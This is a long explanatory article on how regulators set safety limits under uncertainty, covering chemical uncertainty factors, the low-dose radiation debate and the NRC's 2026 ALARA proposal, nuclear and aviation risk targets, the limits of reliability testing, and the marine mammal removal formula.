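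Suppose the median estimate of the benchmark dose is 15 mg/kg/day, three times its lower bound. If 1% of people may experience the effect, these defaults give a median estimate of the human dose of 15 ÷ (4.7 × 1 × 9.7), or about 0.33 mg/kg/day. Combining the uncertainties gives a 90% interval from about 0.04 to 2.8 mg/kg/day, a roughly 70-fold range. The next table shows how the result depends on the share of people who may be affected.

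| Share who may be affected | Confidence that 0.05 mg/kg/day is low enough | Dose for 95% confidence (mg/kg/day) | Resulting limit for water (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 0.098 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 93% | 0.039 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 77% | 0.013 | 0.09 |

The traditional dose of 0.05 is therefore slightly too high for the target of 1% with 95% confidence, and about four times too high if only one person in 1,000 may be affected, but a regulator cannot tell this from the number alone.

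The calculation also shows which research would help most. Human variation contributes nearly half of the total uncertainty (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale), and the rat experiment about a quarter. Even if a new experiment measured the benchmark dose perfectly and confirmed the estimate of 15, the permitted dose would rise only from 0.039 to about 0.052.

The method's main weakness is that the default distributions are uncertain too. The one for differences between animals and people, for example, comes from a limited set of effects and a possibly biased sample of chemicals. WHO calls this secondary uncertainty and advises assessors to vary the distributions and see whether their conclusion changes. Some gaps in the data are too large for any default distribution to cover. If assessors know only that one dose caused harm, but not how much harm, the uncertainty has no upper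 limit.

The Dutch public health institute RIVM maintains a spreadsheet tool that does these calculations. It also plots the uncertainty in the permitted dose against the uncertainty in people's exposure (*APROBA PLUS manual 2.0*, 2025). The comparison is useful because even a very uncertain limit may be good enough if exposure is far below it.

### What happens when cautious factors multiply

Critics of uncertainty factors often argue that multiplying several cautious values produces a result far more cautious than anyone intended. The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. Take two independent lognormal factors, each with a median of 3 and a 95th percentile of 10. Multiplying the two 95th percentiles gives 100, but both factors are unlikely to be that high for the same chemical. To find the true 95th percentile of the product, combine the distances from the medians like independent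 measurement errors, but on a logarithmic scale:

- median of the product: 3 × 3 = 9
- distance of each 95th percentile from its median: ln(10 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.20
- combined distance: √(1.20² + 1.20²) ≈ 1.70
- 95th percentile of the product: 9 × e^1.70 ≈ 49

A factor of 100 would be at about the 99th percentile, and the gap between the product and the 95th percentile widens with each factor added. With four such factors (all invented), the product is 10,000 and the 95th percentile is about 900.

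This also happens with real data. WHO describes a case in which researchers estimated how mice and people process trichloroacetic acid. The 95th percentile was 2.50 times the median for one quantity and 1.35 times for the other. Multiplying these ratios gives about 3.4, but the correct combined ratio is 2.62.

This doesn't show that the traditional factors of 10 are too cautious, because they aren't 95th percentiles. WHO's median estimate of the factor needed to protect all but 1% of people is 9.7, so a factor of 10 for human variation has only about an even chance of being enough. The factor of 10 between rats and people is more cautious, at roughly the 87th percentile of WHO's distribution. Together, the traditional factors give limits that are reasonably, but not extremely, protective by the standard of protecting all but 1% of people. When WHO tested the traditional calculation on 16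 typical cases, the chance that the limit met that standard was at least 76% and mostly above 90%.

The objection is much stronger against an assessor who chooses a near-worst value at every step. For the invented chemical, dividing the lower bound of 5 by the 95th percentile of each adjustment gives about 0.007 mg/kg/day. That is less than a fifth of the dose that gives 95% confidence, and it gives more than 99.8%. A regulator may want that much protection, but should choose it deliberately, because meeting the stricter limit will cost more.

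The correction depends on the factors being independent. If chemicals that are unusually toxic to people compared with rats also tend to affect people very unequally, the two factors will be high together more often, and the 95th percentile will be above 49. With perfect correlation it would be 100.

### Drawing a straight line to zero

Dividing by uncertainty factors makes sense if the body can cope with doses below some threshold without harm. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, regulators often assume that no such threshold exists, because a single mutation might start a tumour. They then draw a straight line from the starting dose down to zero, so that a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk.

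Suppose a chemical of this kind has a lower bound of 5 mg/kg/day on the dose that causes an extra cancer risk of 10%. On a straight line, the dose for a one-in-a-million risk is 100,000 times lower, or 0.00005 mg/kg/day. Dividing the 5 mg/kg/day by 100 instead would give 0.05 mg/kg/day, which is 1,000 times higher, and the straight line predicts an extra cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 at that dose. The assumed shape of the curve matters far more here than the precision of the experiment. The straight line may also produce a limit below what laboratories can detect.

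EFSA avoids setting a permitted dose for chemicals that damage DNA and cause cancer. Instead, its assessors divide the starting dose by people's estimated exposure to get a margin of exposure. They generally consider a margin of 10,000 or more to be of low concern for public health. If risk falls in proportion to dose below the starting dose, that margin corresponds to a risk of at most about 1 in 100,000. Assessors can use the margin to rank chemicals without claiming to know the risk at very low doses, but choosing 10,000 as the threshold still involves a judgment about what level of risk matters.

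No feasible animal experiment can check the line at such doses, because a one-in-a-million risk would mean one extra tumour, on average, in a million animals. One argument for the line is that a chemical may add to processes that already cause cancer in the population, in which case even a small dose would add some risk. The main argument against it is that cells repair DNA and break down toxic chemicals, and may do both completely at low doses. Some carcinogens also seem to act only by injuring tissue repeatedly, and for those a threshold is plausible.

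### The dispute over low doses of radiation

Radiation protection rests on the same assumption, known as the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. Researchers agree that high doses cause cancer, and the model extends that risk in a straight line down to low doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, puts the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological harm. The US limit for the public is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from licensed operations. At that rate, a year at the limit adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is below the UK's upper level of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.

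The effects of low radiation doses are hard to study because they would add few cancers to the many that occur anyway. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, as David Brenner of Columbia University explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Suppose 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv, and the true risk is 5 extra cancers per 100 people per sievert. The radiation would cause 50 cancers in addition to the roughly 40,000 expected without it, while chance alone moves the total by about 155 in either direction. At 100 mSv there would be 500 extra cancers, which a careful study might detect. Researchers need about 100 times as many people to measure the effect of a tenth of the dose equally clearly.

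The case against LNT draws on population studies and biology. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes a July 2025 report by researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, who found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates. They also pointed to how cells repair radiation damage. The Health Physics Society, a professional body, likewise holds that observed effects below about 100 mSv above background are "not statistically different from zero". The Idaho researchers recommended raising the public limit to 5 mSv a year.

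The statistical part of this case has the same flaw as the NOAEL. A study too small to detect an effect will find no significant effect whether or not there is one, and even if the straight line is correct, most studies of low doses will find none. The argument from cell repair is better because it gives a reason for a threshold, but repair can be imperfect, and the argument doesn't show where a threshold would be.

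The largest studies of workers give some support to the straight line. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that death rates from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of radiation (for this kind of exposure, a gray is roughly a sievert). When the analysis was restricted to workers whose total dose was below 100 milligrays, the estimated slope roughly doubled, though the estimate was less precise. This is evidence against a threshold near 100 mSv, but it is weaker evidence about doses of 1 mSv, because effects that small can't be separated from chance or from differences in how workers live, even in a study this large.

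In 2015 the US regulator, the NRC, received three petitions to abandon LNT on the grounds that low doses may even be beneficial. It refused them in 2021, finding no convincing evidence of a threshold, as The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* reports. The NRC also noted that the main scientific advisory bodies, including the US National Academy of Sciences, supported continued use of the model. Its reasoning puts the burden of proof on those who claim that low doses are safe. This is a defensible way to protect people under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate at low doses.

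### The 2025 executive order

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and the rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires operators to keep doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can. The order also directed the agency to "specifically consider adopting determinate radiation limits", meaning fixed doses below which it would treat radiation as safe.

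The NRC published its proposal on July 15, 2026, after several postponements. It dropped the rule but kept LNT, which the agency concluded "continues to be the most appropriate model" for radiation protection, as quoted by AIP, the American Institute of Physics. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC found that the evidence doesn't support declaring any dose categorically free of cancer risk, and that little new evidence had appeared since its last review.

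The NRC's proposed rule would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which duties such as monitoring and training begin when expected doses pass certain percentages of the limits. The main limits would stay at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public, as NRC (2026) emphasised. But Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the rule would raise dose limits for the radioactive material that plants release and let some workers exceed the ordinary limit in special circumstances. Existing operators could keep their current programmes.

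NRC Chairman Ho Nieh compared ALARA to requiring drivers on a road with a 55-mile-per-hour limit to also go "as slow as reasonably achievable". He argued that reactor designers can't tell what such a rule requires. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the agency also says that ALARA led to subjective enforcement and spending without meaningful safety benefits. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that removing ALARA would take away companies' incentive to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public.

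Nieh's complaint about vagueness is fair, but the proposal is hard to reconcile with the model the NRC has kept. If risk falls in proportion to dose, reducing a dose from 1 mSv to 0.5 prevents as much harm as reducing it from 1.5 to 1. Reductions below the limit still prevent harm, so the reason for not requiring them has to be cost or clarity. The NRC could have made the duty clearer without abolishing it, for example by stating how much an operator must be willing to spend for each unit of dose avoided. The UK's test of gross disproportion works in a similar way.

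Public comments closed on August 31, and Texas Public Radio reported that month that the rule could take effect early in 2027.

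## Dividing a system-wide target among causes and components

Inspectors can measure what people eat, drink or breathe while the exposure is happening, but with a reactor accident or an air crash there is nothing to measure until it is too late to prevent harm. For such hazards, the link model is a calculated sequence of failures, which engineers work through backwards. They start from the risk that a person is allowed to face, work out how often the whole system may fail, and divide that allowance among the causes of failure until they reach parts that someone can test.

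### From a risk of death to core damage

The NRC's health objectives limit the yearly risk of prompt death for someone living near a reactor to 5×10⁻⁷ and the risk of fatal cancer to 2×10⁻⁶, each 0.1% of the ordinary risk. Engineers can't check a pump or a valve against those limits. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, describes how the agency's staff turned them into two targets for the reactor itself.

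The first target is for a large early release, in which so much radioactive material escapes so quickly that people nearby have no time to leave. A study of the Surry plant in Virginia put a neighbour's chance of prompt death after such a release at about 0.03 in a bad case. Dividing the health objective by that chance gives the permitted frequency:

5×10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7×10⁻⁵ a year

The staff rounded this down to 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000 years. The second target is for core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel. The highest chance of a later fatal cancer in the Surry study was 0.004:

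2×10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.004 = 5×10⁻⁴ a year

They rounded this down to 10⁻⁴, or once in 10,000 years. Multiplying back shows how much room the rounding left.

| Target | Permitted frequency a year | Chance of death if it happens | Resulting risk a year | Share of the health objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large early release | 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 | 3×10⁻⁷ | 60% |
| Core damage | 10⁻⁴ | 0.004 | 4×10⁻⁷ | 20% |

The real margin at Surry is much wider, because the staff assumed that every core damage accident ends in the worst kind of release, as if the containment building always failed. The study's estimated frequency for the release behind the 0.004 figure is less than once in a billion years. For the seven releases that contribute most to early deaths, the average chance of death, weighted by frequency, is about 0.011 rather than 0.03. The total risk of prompt death from all releases is about 1.6×10⁻⁸ a year,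 or 3% of the health objective.

The rounding also keeps the targets stable when background risks change. US cancer deaths fell to about 1.4 per 1,000 people in 2022, which would lower the calculated core damage figure from 5×10⁻⁴ to 3.5×10⁻⁴, but the new figure would still round down to 10⁻⁴.

But both targets are based on one plant, which produces 2,441 megawatts of heat. A 5-megawatt microreactor contains far less radioactive material, so core damage would do less harm, and a limit of 10⁻⁴ would be stricter than the health objective requires. The same limit can be too loose where several large reactors share a site. On the staff's pessimistic assumptions, eight reactors that each just met the core damage target would together expose neighbours to a cancer risk of 3.2×10⁻⁶ a year, which exceeds the objective.

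A target for part of a system can also become stricter than the aim behind it. In 1986, the Commission suggested that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million years, but it never defined the term. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explains that the NRC stopped trying to define it in 1993 because any definition would have made the guideline stricter than the health objectives. When the agency's advisers later proposed making the core damage figure a fundamental goal, its staff objected for a similar reason and kept the figure as a secondary goal.

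The objection assumes that deaths are the only harm that matters. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi caused limited direct harm from radiation, but it contaminated a large area and forced people to leave their homes for years. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that safety goals should include a separate limit on large releases. This is a good reason for a stricter target, but a regulator who accepts it should derive the number from the loss of homes and land, because the risk of death would justify only a looser one.

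### How event trees and fault trees work

Engineers connect these targets to individual machines with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safeguard and traces its possible causes.

Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Emergency generators should then start. If they don't, a steam-driven pump should cool the core until the supply returns. Say the chance of having no emergency power is 0.0005 and the chance that the pump also fails is 0.1 (all the numbers in this example are invented). The branch of the event tree on which both fail ends in core damage, with a frequency of:

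0.04 × 0.0005 × 0.1 = 2×10⁻⁶ a year

This one sequence uses up 2% of the core damage target of 10⁻⁴. Analysts repeat the exercise for burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, and then add up every sequence that ends in core damage.

The figure of 0.0005 comes from a fault tree. The plant has two generators, either of which can supply enough power, and each fails to start once in 50 attempts. Both have to fail before power is lost, so their probabilities multiply: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The plant also loses power if the generators' shared switchboard fails, which has a probability of 0.0001. Either cause is enough, so the two probabilities add up to about 0.0005.

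Technicians can check a generator against its target by starting it a few hundred times and counting the failures. If each generator failed once in 20 attempts, the chance of having no emergency power would rise to 0.0026. The sequence would then happen about 10⁻⁵ times a year, a tenth of the whole plant's allowance. The diagrams don't determine how to correct this, so the designer could buy better generators or a more reliable pump, or offset the excess by reducing the risk from fires.

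Some regulators set targets at this level themselves. Canada, India and Romania require safety systems to fail less than once in 1,000 times they are needed, according to *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026). Canada requires reactor shutdown to fail less than once in 100,000 times.

### How nuclear regulators use the numbers

The survey by Gordon and colleagues draws on more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. A selection of its core damage figures shows how much practice varies.

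| Country | Core damage per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁴ | Objective |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴ for existing plants, 10⁻⁵ for new ones | Limits |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for existing plants | Limit and objective |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ | Objective for existing plants, limit for new ones |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ | Limit |

A plant must stay within a limit, whereas an objective is a level to aim for. Regulators in Belgium, Germany and Spain set no number, and Sweden's regulator has operators choose and justify their own.

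The figures are also hard to compare because they cover different causes. France's limit of 10⁻⁵ for new plants includes natural hazards, while its objective of 10⁻⁶ excludes them. At a site prone to earthquakes, the objective could be easier to meet than the limit.

Regulators also use the calculations to judge changes to a plant. South Korea refuses a change that would add more than 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency. It generally allows one that adds less than 10⁻⁶ if the plant's existing frequency is below 10⁻⁴, and examines the cases in between. Hungary allows no change that increases risk.

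In the United States, the NRC has written a new licensing rule, Part 53, to cover reactors that differ from the large water-cooled kind. Its staff wanted to require applicants to show that a plant meets the health objectives, which would have made those objectives a legal requirement for the first time. White reports that all four commissioners opposed this, partly because it would have been inflexible. They asked instead for a "comprehensive risk metric", a measure that approximates the total risk from a plant. Under the final rule, which the Commission affirmed on March 25, 2026, applicants propose both the measure and the level their plant should achieve (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). In August, the agency invited comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (NRC, 2026), a draft guide to the measures its staff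 will accept.

This avoids applying Surry's conditional chances of death to reactors that could never release as much. But the applicant builds the model, picks the measure and suggests the pass mark, so the protection depends on how closely NRC staff examine all three. White, whose organisation promotes advanced reactors and had proposed replacing the health objectives, warned in 2024 that it was unclear what technical basis the NRC would accept for a measure.

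In Japan, by contrast, a common target may be too easy. Gordon and colleagues list 10⁻⁴ as the Japanese regulator's objective, and discussions continue about formally adopting safety goals. But operators there already report core damage frequencies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Zheng and colleagues argue that a target of 10⁻⁴ would give those operators no reason to improve and could revive the complacency that preceded Fukushima. They also oppose a strict target of 10⁻⁶ because of what they call the "curse of 10⁻⁶", in which operators might adjust their models, knowingly or not, until they met the target.

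The proposal has two levels. The regulator would set health objectives as an absolute upper limit, and each operator would set targets for its own plant below its current estimate of the risk. Reviews every ten years would reset those targets. One weakness is that an operator could start with a pessimistic estimate and later appear to reduce the risk just by refining the model. To guard against this, the proposal requires physical improvements to the plant. Somebody still has to check the estimates, and the paper acknowledges that Japan's regulator mostly comments on operators' assessments without verifying them independently.

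### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators divide their target more simply. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart starts from the historical record, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators reasoned that new designs should do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could each cause a catastrophe:

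- serious accidents from all causes: 10⁻⁶ per flight hour
- the tenth due to systems: 10⁻⁷ per flight hour
- each of 100 failure conditions: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A failure condition here means an outcome, such as the loss of all flight controls, that may have several causes. Suppose airlines operate 1,000 aircraft of one type for 30 years, with each flying 3,000 hours a year. The fleet would fly 90 million hours. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the chance of any given catastrophic failure condition occurring in that time would be about 9%, so designers should not expect it to happen during the life of the fleet.

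The guidance states that the number 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at 10⁻⁹, their total would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, as high as the original accident rate from all causes. The equal shares are arbitrary too, because some failures are much cheaper to prevent than others. The practical advantage is that a team designing the brakes can check its own work against 10⁻⁹ without waiting for a numerical analysis of every other system on the aircraft.

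Less serious failures have looser targets. The target is 10⁻⁷ per hour for a "hazardous" failure, which may kill a few people or leave the crew barely able to cope, and 10⁻⁵ for a "major" one, which significantly increases the crew's workload. Regulators also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems. This rule protects against mistakes in the calculation, because a designer can't satisfy it by claiming that one part almost never breaks.

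### Causes that the calculation leaves out

The total risk calculated from a tree covers only the accidents that analysts included in it. The NRC's guidance distinguishes uncertainty about the model's numbers, about the model itself, and about whether the model is complete. More data on generators can reduce uncertainty about the numbers, but will not reveal a missing branch.

Fukushima illustrates the problem. Zheng and colleagues write that the plant's safeguards relied on assumptions that neglected severe natural hazards, and that its operator postponed measures against tsunamis in 2008. The 2011 tsunami then disabled equipment meant to provide several separate layers of protection. Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power.

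That was also a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. In the invented example, two generators that each fail once in 50 attempts would both fail with a probability of 0.0004 if their failures were independent. But if 5% of each generator's failures come from a shared cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel, that cause alone has a probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The total chance of no emergency power, including independent failures and the switchboard, then rises from 0.0005 to nearly 0.0015.

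A third generator then helps far less than the simple calculation suggests. If all failures were independent, it would cut the chance of having no power to about 0.0001, and almost all of the remaining risk would come from the switchboard. If bad fuel can stop all three generators, the chance stays at about 0.0011. A separate fuel supply would reduce the risk more than a fourth generator would.

An airliner failed in the same way in 1989. The tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. The crew managed a crash landing, but more than 110 of the 296 people on board died. Treating the three systems as independent would have made the loss of all three seem almost impossible.

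Designers can also misjudge what a failure will lead to. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within 22 months of the type entering service, after an automatic system responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of the system in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and respond in time. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were flying, so the fleet would have logged less than 7 million hours even if it had flown nonstop. The crash rate was therefore at least 280 times the 10⁻⁹ per hour allowed for a catastrophic failure. Because Boeing had misclassified the failure, sensor failures as rare as those behind the two crashes could still have met the target for a major failure, which permits one in every 100,000 hours.

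### Comparing core damage targets with the record

The operating history of nuclear power gives a rough check on the calculations. By the mid-2020s, commercial power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Three accidents in that time caused large-scale melting of fuel: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where fuel melted in three reactors. That is 1.5×10⁻⁴ accidents per reactor-year, or 2.5×10⁻⁴ if each damaged reactor counts separately. Adding partial meltdowns at early reactors would raise both figures.

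Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a worse record than the target of 10⁻⁴, but three are too few to show that the average reactor missed it. A rate of exactly 10⁻⁴ would produce two accidents on average over that period, and the chance of three or more would be about a third. A rate of 10⁻⁵ would produce 0.2 on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 900. The record is therefore strong evidence that the average rate has been higher than 10⁻⁵.

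Operators can fairly answer that this average mixes old and new designs, and that they have corrected many weaknesses since each accident. Chernobyl's design differed greatly from that of most reactors now running. Today's rate may well be lower, but we cannot yet tell from the record by how much. For core damage from particular external events, such as earthquakes and tsunamis, Zheng and colleagues cite some estimates as low as 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or once in ten billion years. The Earth is less than half that old, so such a figure depends almost entirely on the model.

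### Why testing cannot confirm very low failure rates

If operating records are too short, an engineer might hope to test a system directly. The difficulty is how long the test would take. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that a failure-free test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for λ:

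e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

After T hours of testing without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. The next table shows how long the test has to last.

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
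| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

A single failure would extend the test needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour to about 4.7 billion hours. The test would also have to reproduce real service conditions, and engineers couldn't simply count its hours toward a modified design.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards that operate on demand. About 3,000 successful demands in a row are enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, which makes the Canadian, Indian and Romanian targets testable in principle. Dividing a target among components is useful because engineers can't observe a one-in-a-billion event, but they can test three components that each fail once in 1,000 flights and multiply the failure rates.

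In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether that works for software. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a flight-control program, each version fails once in 1,000 flights, and the aircraft is safe as long as one works. If the versions fail independently, all three will fail together once in a billion flights. But an engineer has to show that they are independent, and the evidence that matters is how often they fail together. Ruling out a joint failure rate above one in a billion takes about as many flights as testing the complete system. Butler and Finelli concluded that splitting up the system does not avoid the impossible test, because the assumption of independence can't be justified without it.

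A 1986 experiment gave good grounds for doubting that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, each written separately by students, through a million tests. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which suggests that different programmers find the same problems hard.

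Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who starts with no strong view about a system's failure rate, and sees it run for T hours without failing, should put the chance of it surviving another t hours at T ÷ (T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 50%. A person who becomes confident of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after such a test must have been nearly confident of it beforehand. That earlier confidence could come from evidence such as careful development or experience with similar systems, but Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence helps too little to establish rates like 10⁻⁹ for complex software.

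Defenders of these targets reply that a number can improve a design even if nobody can verify it. No single component is reliable enough to meet a target of 10⁻⁹, so designers must use several and look for causes that could disable them all. The calculation also shows which failures contribute most to the total, and that ranking may still be right even if every probability is wrong by a factor of ten. This argument is convincing as a defence of using the numbers to compare designs. It gives much less support to telling the public that an aircraft or reactor has a measured failure rate of one in a billion, because the calculation assumes, without measurement, that failures are independent and that every cause has been included, and those assumptions failed in Iowa and at Fukushima.

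Aviation regulators partly accept the criticism and don't ask manufacturers to calculate a failure probability for software errors. Instead, they require stricter development and checking where an error would do more harm, with the strictest level for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe.

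## Limits that tighten when the data are poor

Because EFSA starts from a lower confidence bound, a manufacturer can sometimes raise a permitted dose by paying for a better experiment. US wildlife and fisheries managers go further and recalculate some limits from a formula that includes the uncertainty of the latest survey, whereas a fixed uncertainty factor would stay the same however good or bad the survey was. Managers can also test such a formula on thousands of simulated populations before they apply it to a real one.

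### The limit on deaths of marine mammals

The Marine Mammal Protection Act aims to keep each stock at its "optimum sustainable population". A stock is a group of animals of one species that live in the same area and interbreed. Biologists treat the optimum as a range. The top is the carrying capacity, the number of animals the habitat can support. The bottom is the size at which the stock grows by the most animals a year, which they usually take to be about half of carrying capacity.

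Fishing nets and ships kill many of these animals by accident. In 1994, Congress added a limit called "potential biological removal", the largest number that people may remove each year while still letting the stock reach or stay in its range. Bettridge (2023), in *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports*, sets out how the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) calculates it:

limit = minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

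- The minimum population is a deliberately low estimate, which must give "reasonable assurance" that the stock is at least that large. NMFS uses the 20th percentile of the survey's uncertainty distribution, so there is roughly an 80% chance that the true number is higher.
- The maximum growth rate is how fast a small stock would grow each year if people killed none of it. Without a reliable measurement, NMFS assumes 0.04 for whales and dolphins and 0.12 for seals and sea lions.
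- The recovery factor is between 0.1 and 1. The default is 0.1 for endangered stocks and 0.5 for threatened or depleted stocks and those of unknown status.

A simple model explains why the formula halves the maximum growth rate. In the model, a stock's growth rate falls in a straight line from its maximum, when the stock is very small, to zero at carrying capacity. At half of carrying capacity, the stock grows at half the maximum rate. If people remove that share every year, a smaller stock still grows and a larger one shrinks, so the stock settles at half of carrying capacity, the bottom of the range. The formula's other two terms keep the stock above that level. With an accurate count and a recovery factor of 0.5, it would settle at 75% of carrying capacity.

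In an invented example, a survey estimates that a stock contains 10,000 dolphins. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard uncertainty divided by the estimate, so a CV of 0.5 means a standard uncertainty of 5,000. The minimum population is:

estimate ÷ e^(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

The 0.842 is the distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve to its 20th percentile. For a CV of 0.5, the formula gives 10,000 ÷ 1.49, or about 6,720. The limit is then 6,720 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 67 dolphins a year.

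| CV of the survey | Minimum population | Limit (deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8,460 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 6,720 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 5,530 | 55 |

Real limits can be much smaller. In the mid-2000s, the minimum population of short-finned pilot whales off California, Oregon and Washington was estimated at 149. NMFS used a recovery factor of 0.40 instead of 0.5 because its estimate of how many whales people killed had a CV above 0.8. The limit was 149 × 0.02 × 0.40, or 1.2 whales a year.

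NMFS compares estimated deaths with the limit and leaves no guard band, because the recovery factor already allows for error in that estimate. If deaths exceed the limit, the stock becomes "strategic", so NMFS reviews it every year and may have to draw up a plan to reduce deaths in fisheries.

### How simulations led to the 20th percentile

The Act doesn't say how much assurance is "reasonable". Taylor (1993) had simulated a rule based on the 2.5th percentile, with a recovery factor of 0.5, and nearly every stock ended up well above the bottom of its range. For the invented dolphins with a CV of 0.5, that rule would cut the limit from 67 to 40. Wade (1994), in *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994*, a preliminary report, looked for a less restrictive percentile that would still achieve the Act's aim. Each simulation worked as follows:

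1. A stock with a carrying capacity of 10,000 starts at either 30% or 60% of that number.
2. Every four years, a simulated survey produces an estimate that differs at random from the true number, with a CV of 0.2 or 0.8.
3. The formula turns that estimate into a limit.
4. Each year, people kill about as many animals as the limit allows, with a random scatter of 30%.
5. The simulation runs for 100 years, and the computer repeats it 1,000 times for each combination of conditions.

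Wade put the bottom of the range at 60% of carrying capacity and set two criteria for success. At least 95% of the runs had to end within the range after 100 years, and 95% of the stocks that started at the bottom of the range had to be within it after 20 years.

When the surveys were precise, the rule met the 100-year criterion even if it used the middle of the distribution. With a CV of 0.8, meeting the criterion required the 40th percentile for whales and dolphins and the 20th for seals. Seals probably needed more caution because their populations grow faster, which permits a larger catch, so an overestimate does more damage before the next survey. Wade chose the 20th percentile for both groups.

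A rule with only 80% assurance at each survey can succeed 95% of the time because a century contains 25 surveys, whose random errors tend to offset one another. A shared bias does not cancel, so Wade also ran six trials with faulty data. In three, the estimates of deaths, population or growth were wrong by a factor of two. In two others, the surveys or the number of deaths varied far more than managers believed, and in the last, surveys took place only every eight years. With recovery factors of 0.65 for whales and dolphins and 0.50 for seals, about 95% of the runs still ended within the range.

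Wade published a revised version in 1998, with the bottom of the range normally at 50% of carrying capacity. Punt, Siple and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robustness of potential biological removal to monitoring, environmental, and management uncertainties* that this version supported 0.5 as the default recovery factor for both groups. That factor helps because it halves the limit, which offsets the doubling that occurs when a survey counts twice as many animals as there are.

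The criteria for success were value judgements. A rule can meet them even if a depleted stock takes a century to recover and 5% of stocks fail to recover. For endangered stocks, Wade instead required a 95% probability that human-caused deaths would lengthen recovery by no more than 10%. A recovery factor of 0.15 met this criterion, and NMFS now uses 0.1.

### Testing the rule on more realistic populations

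A simulation can test a rule only against the problems its designer includes. Wade modelled each population as a single number that grew along a smooth curve. Punt and colleagues instead tracked animals by age and sex and let births and deaths vary randomly. Their four simulated species were based on humpback whales, bottlenose dolphins, a fur seal and a sea lion.

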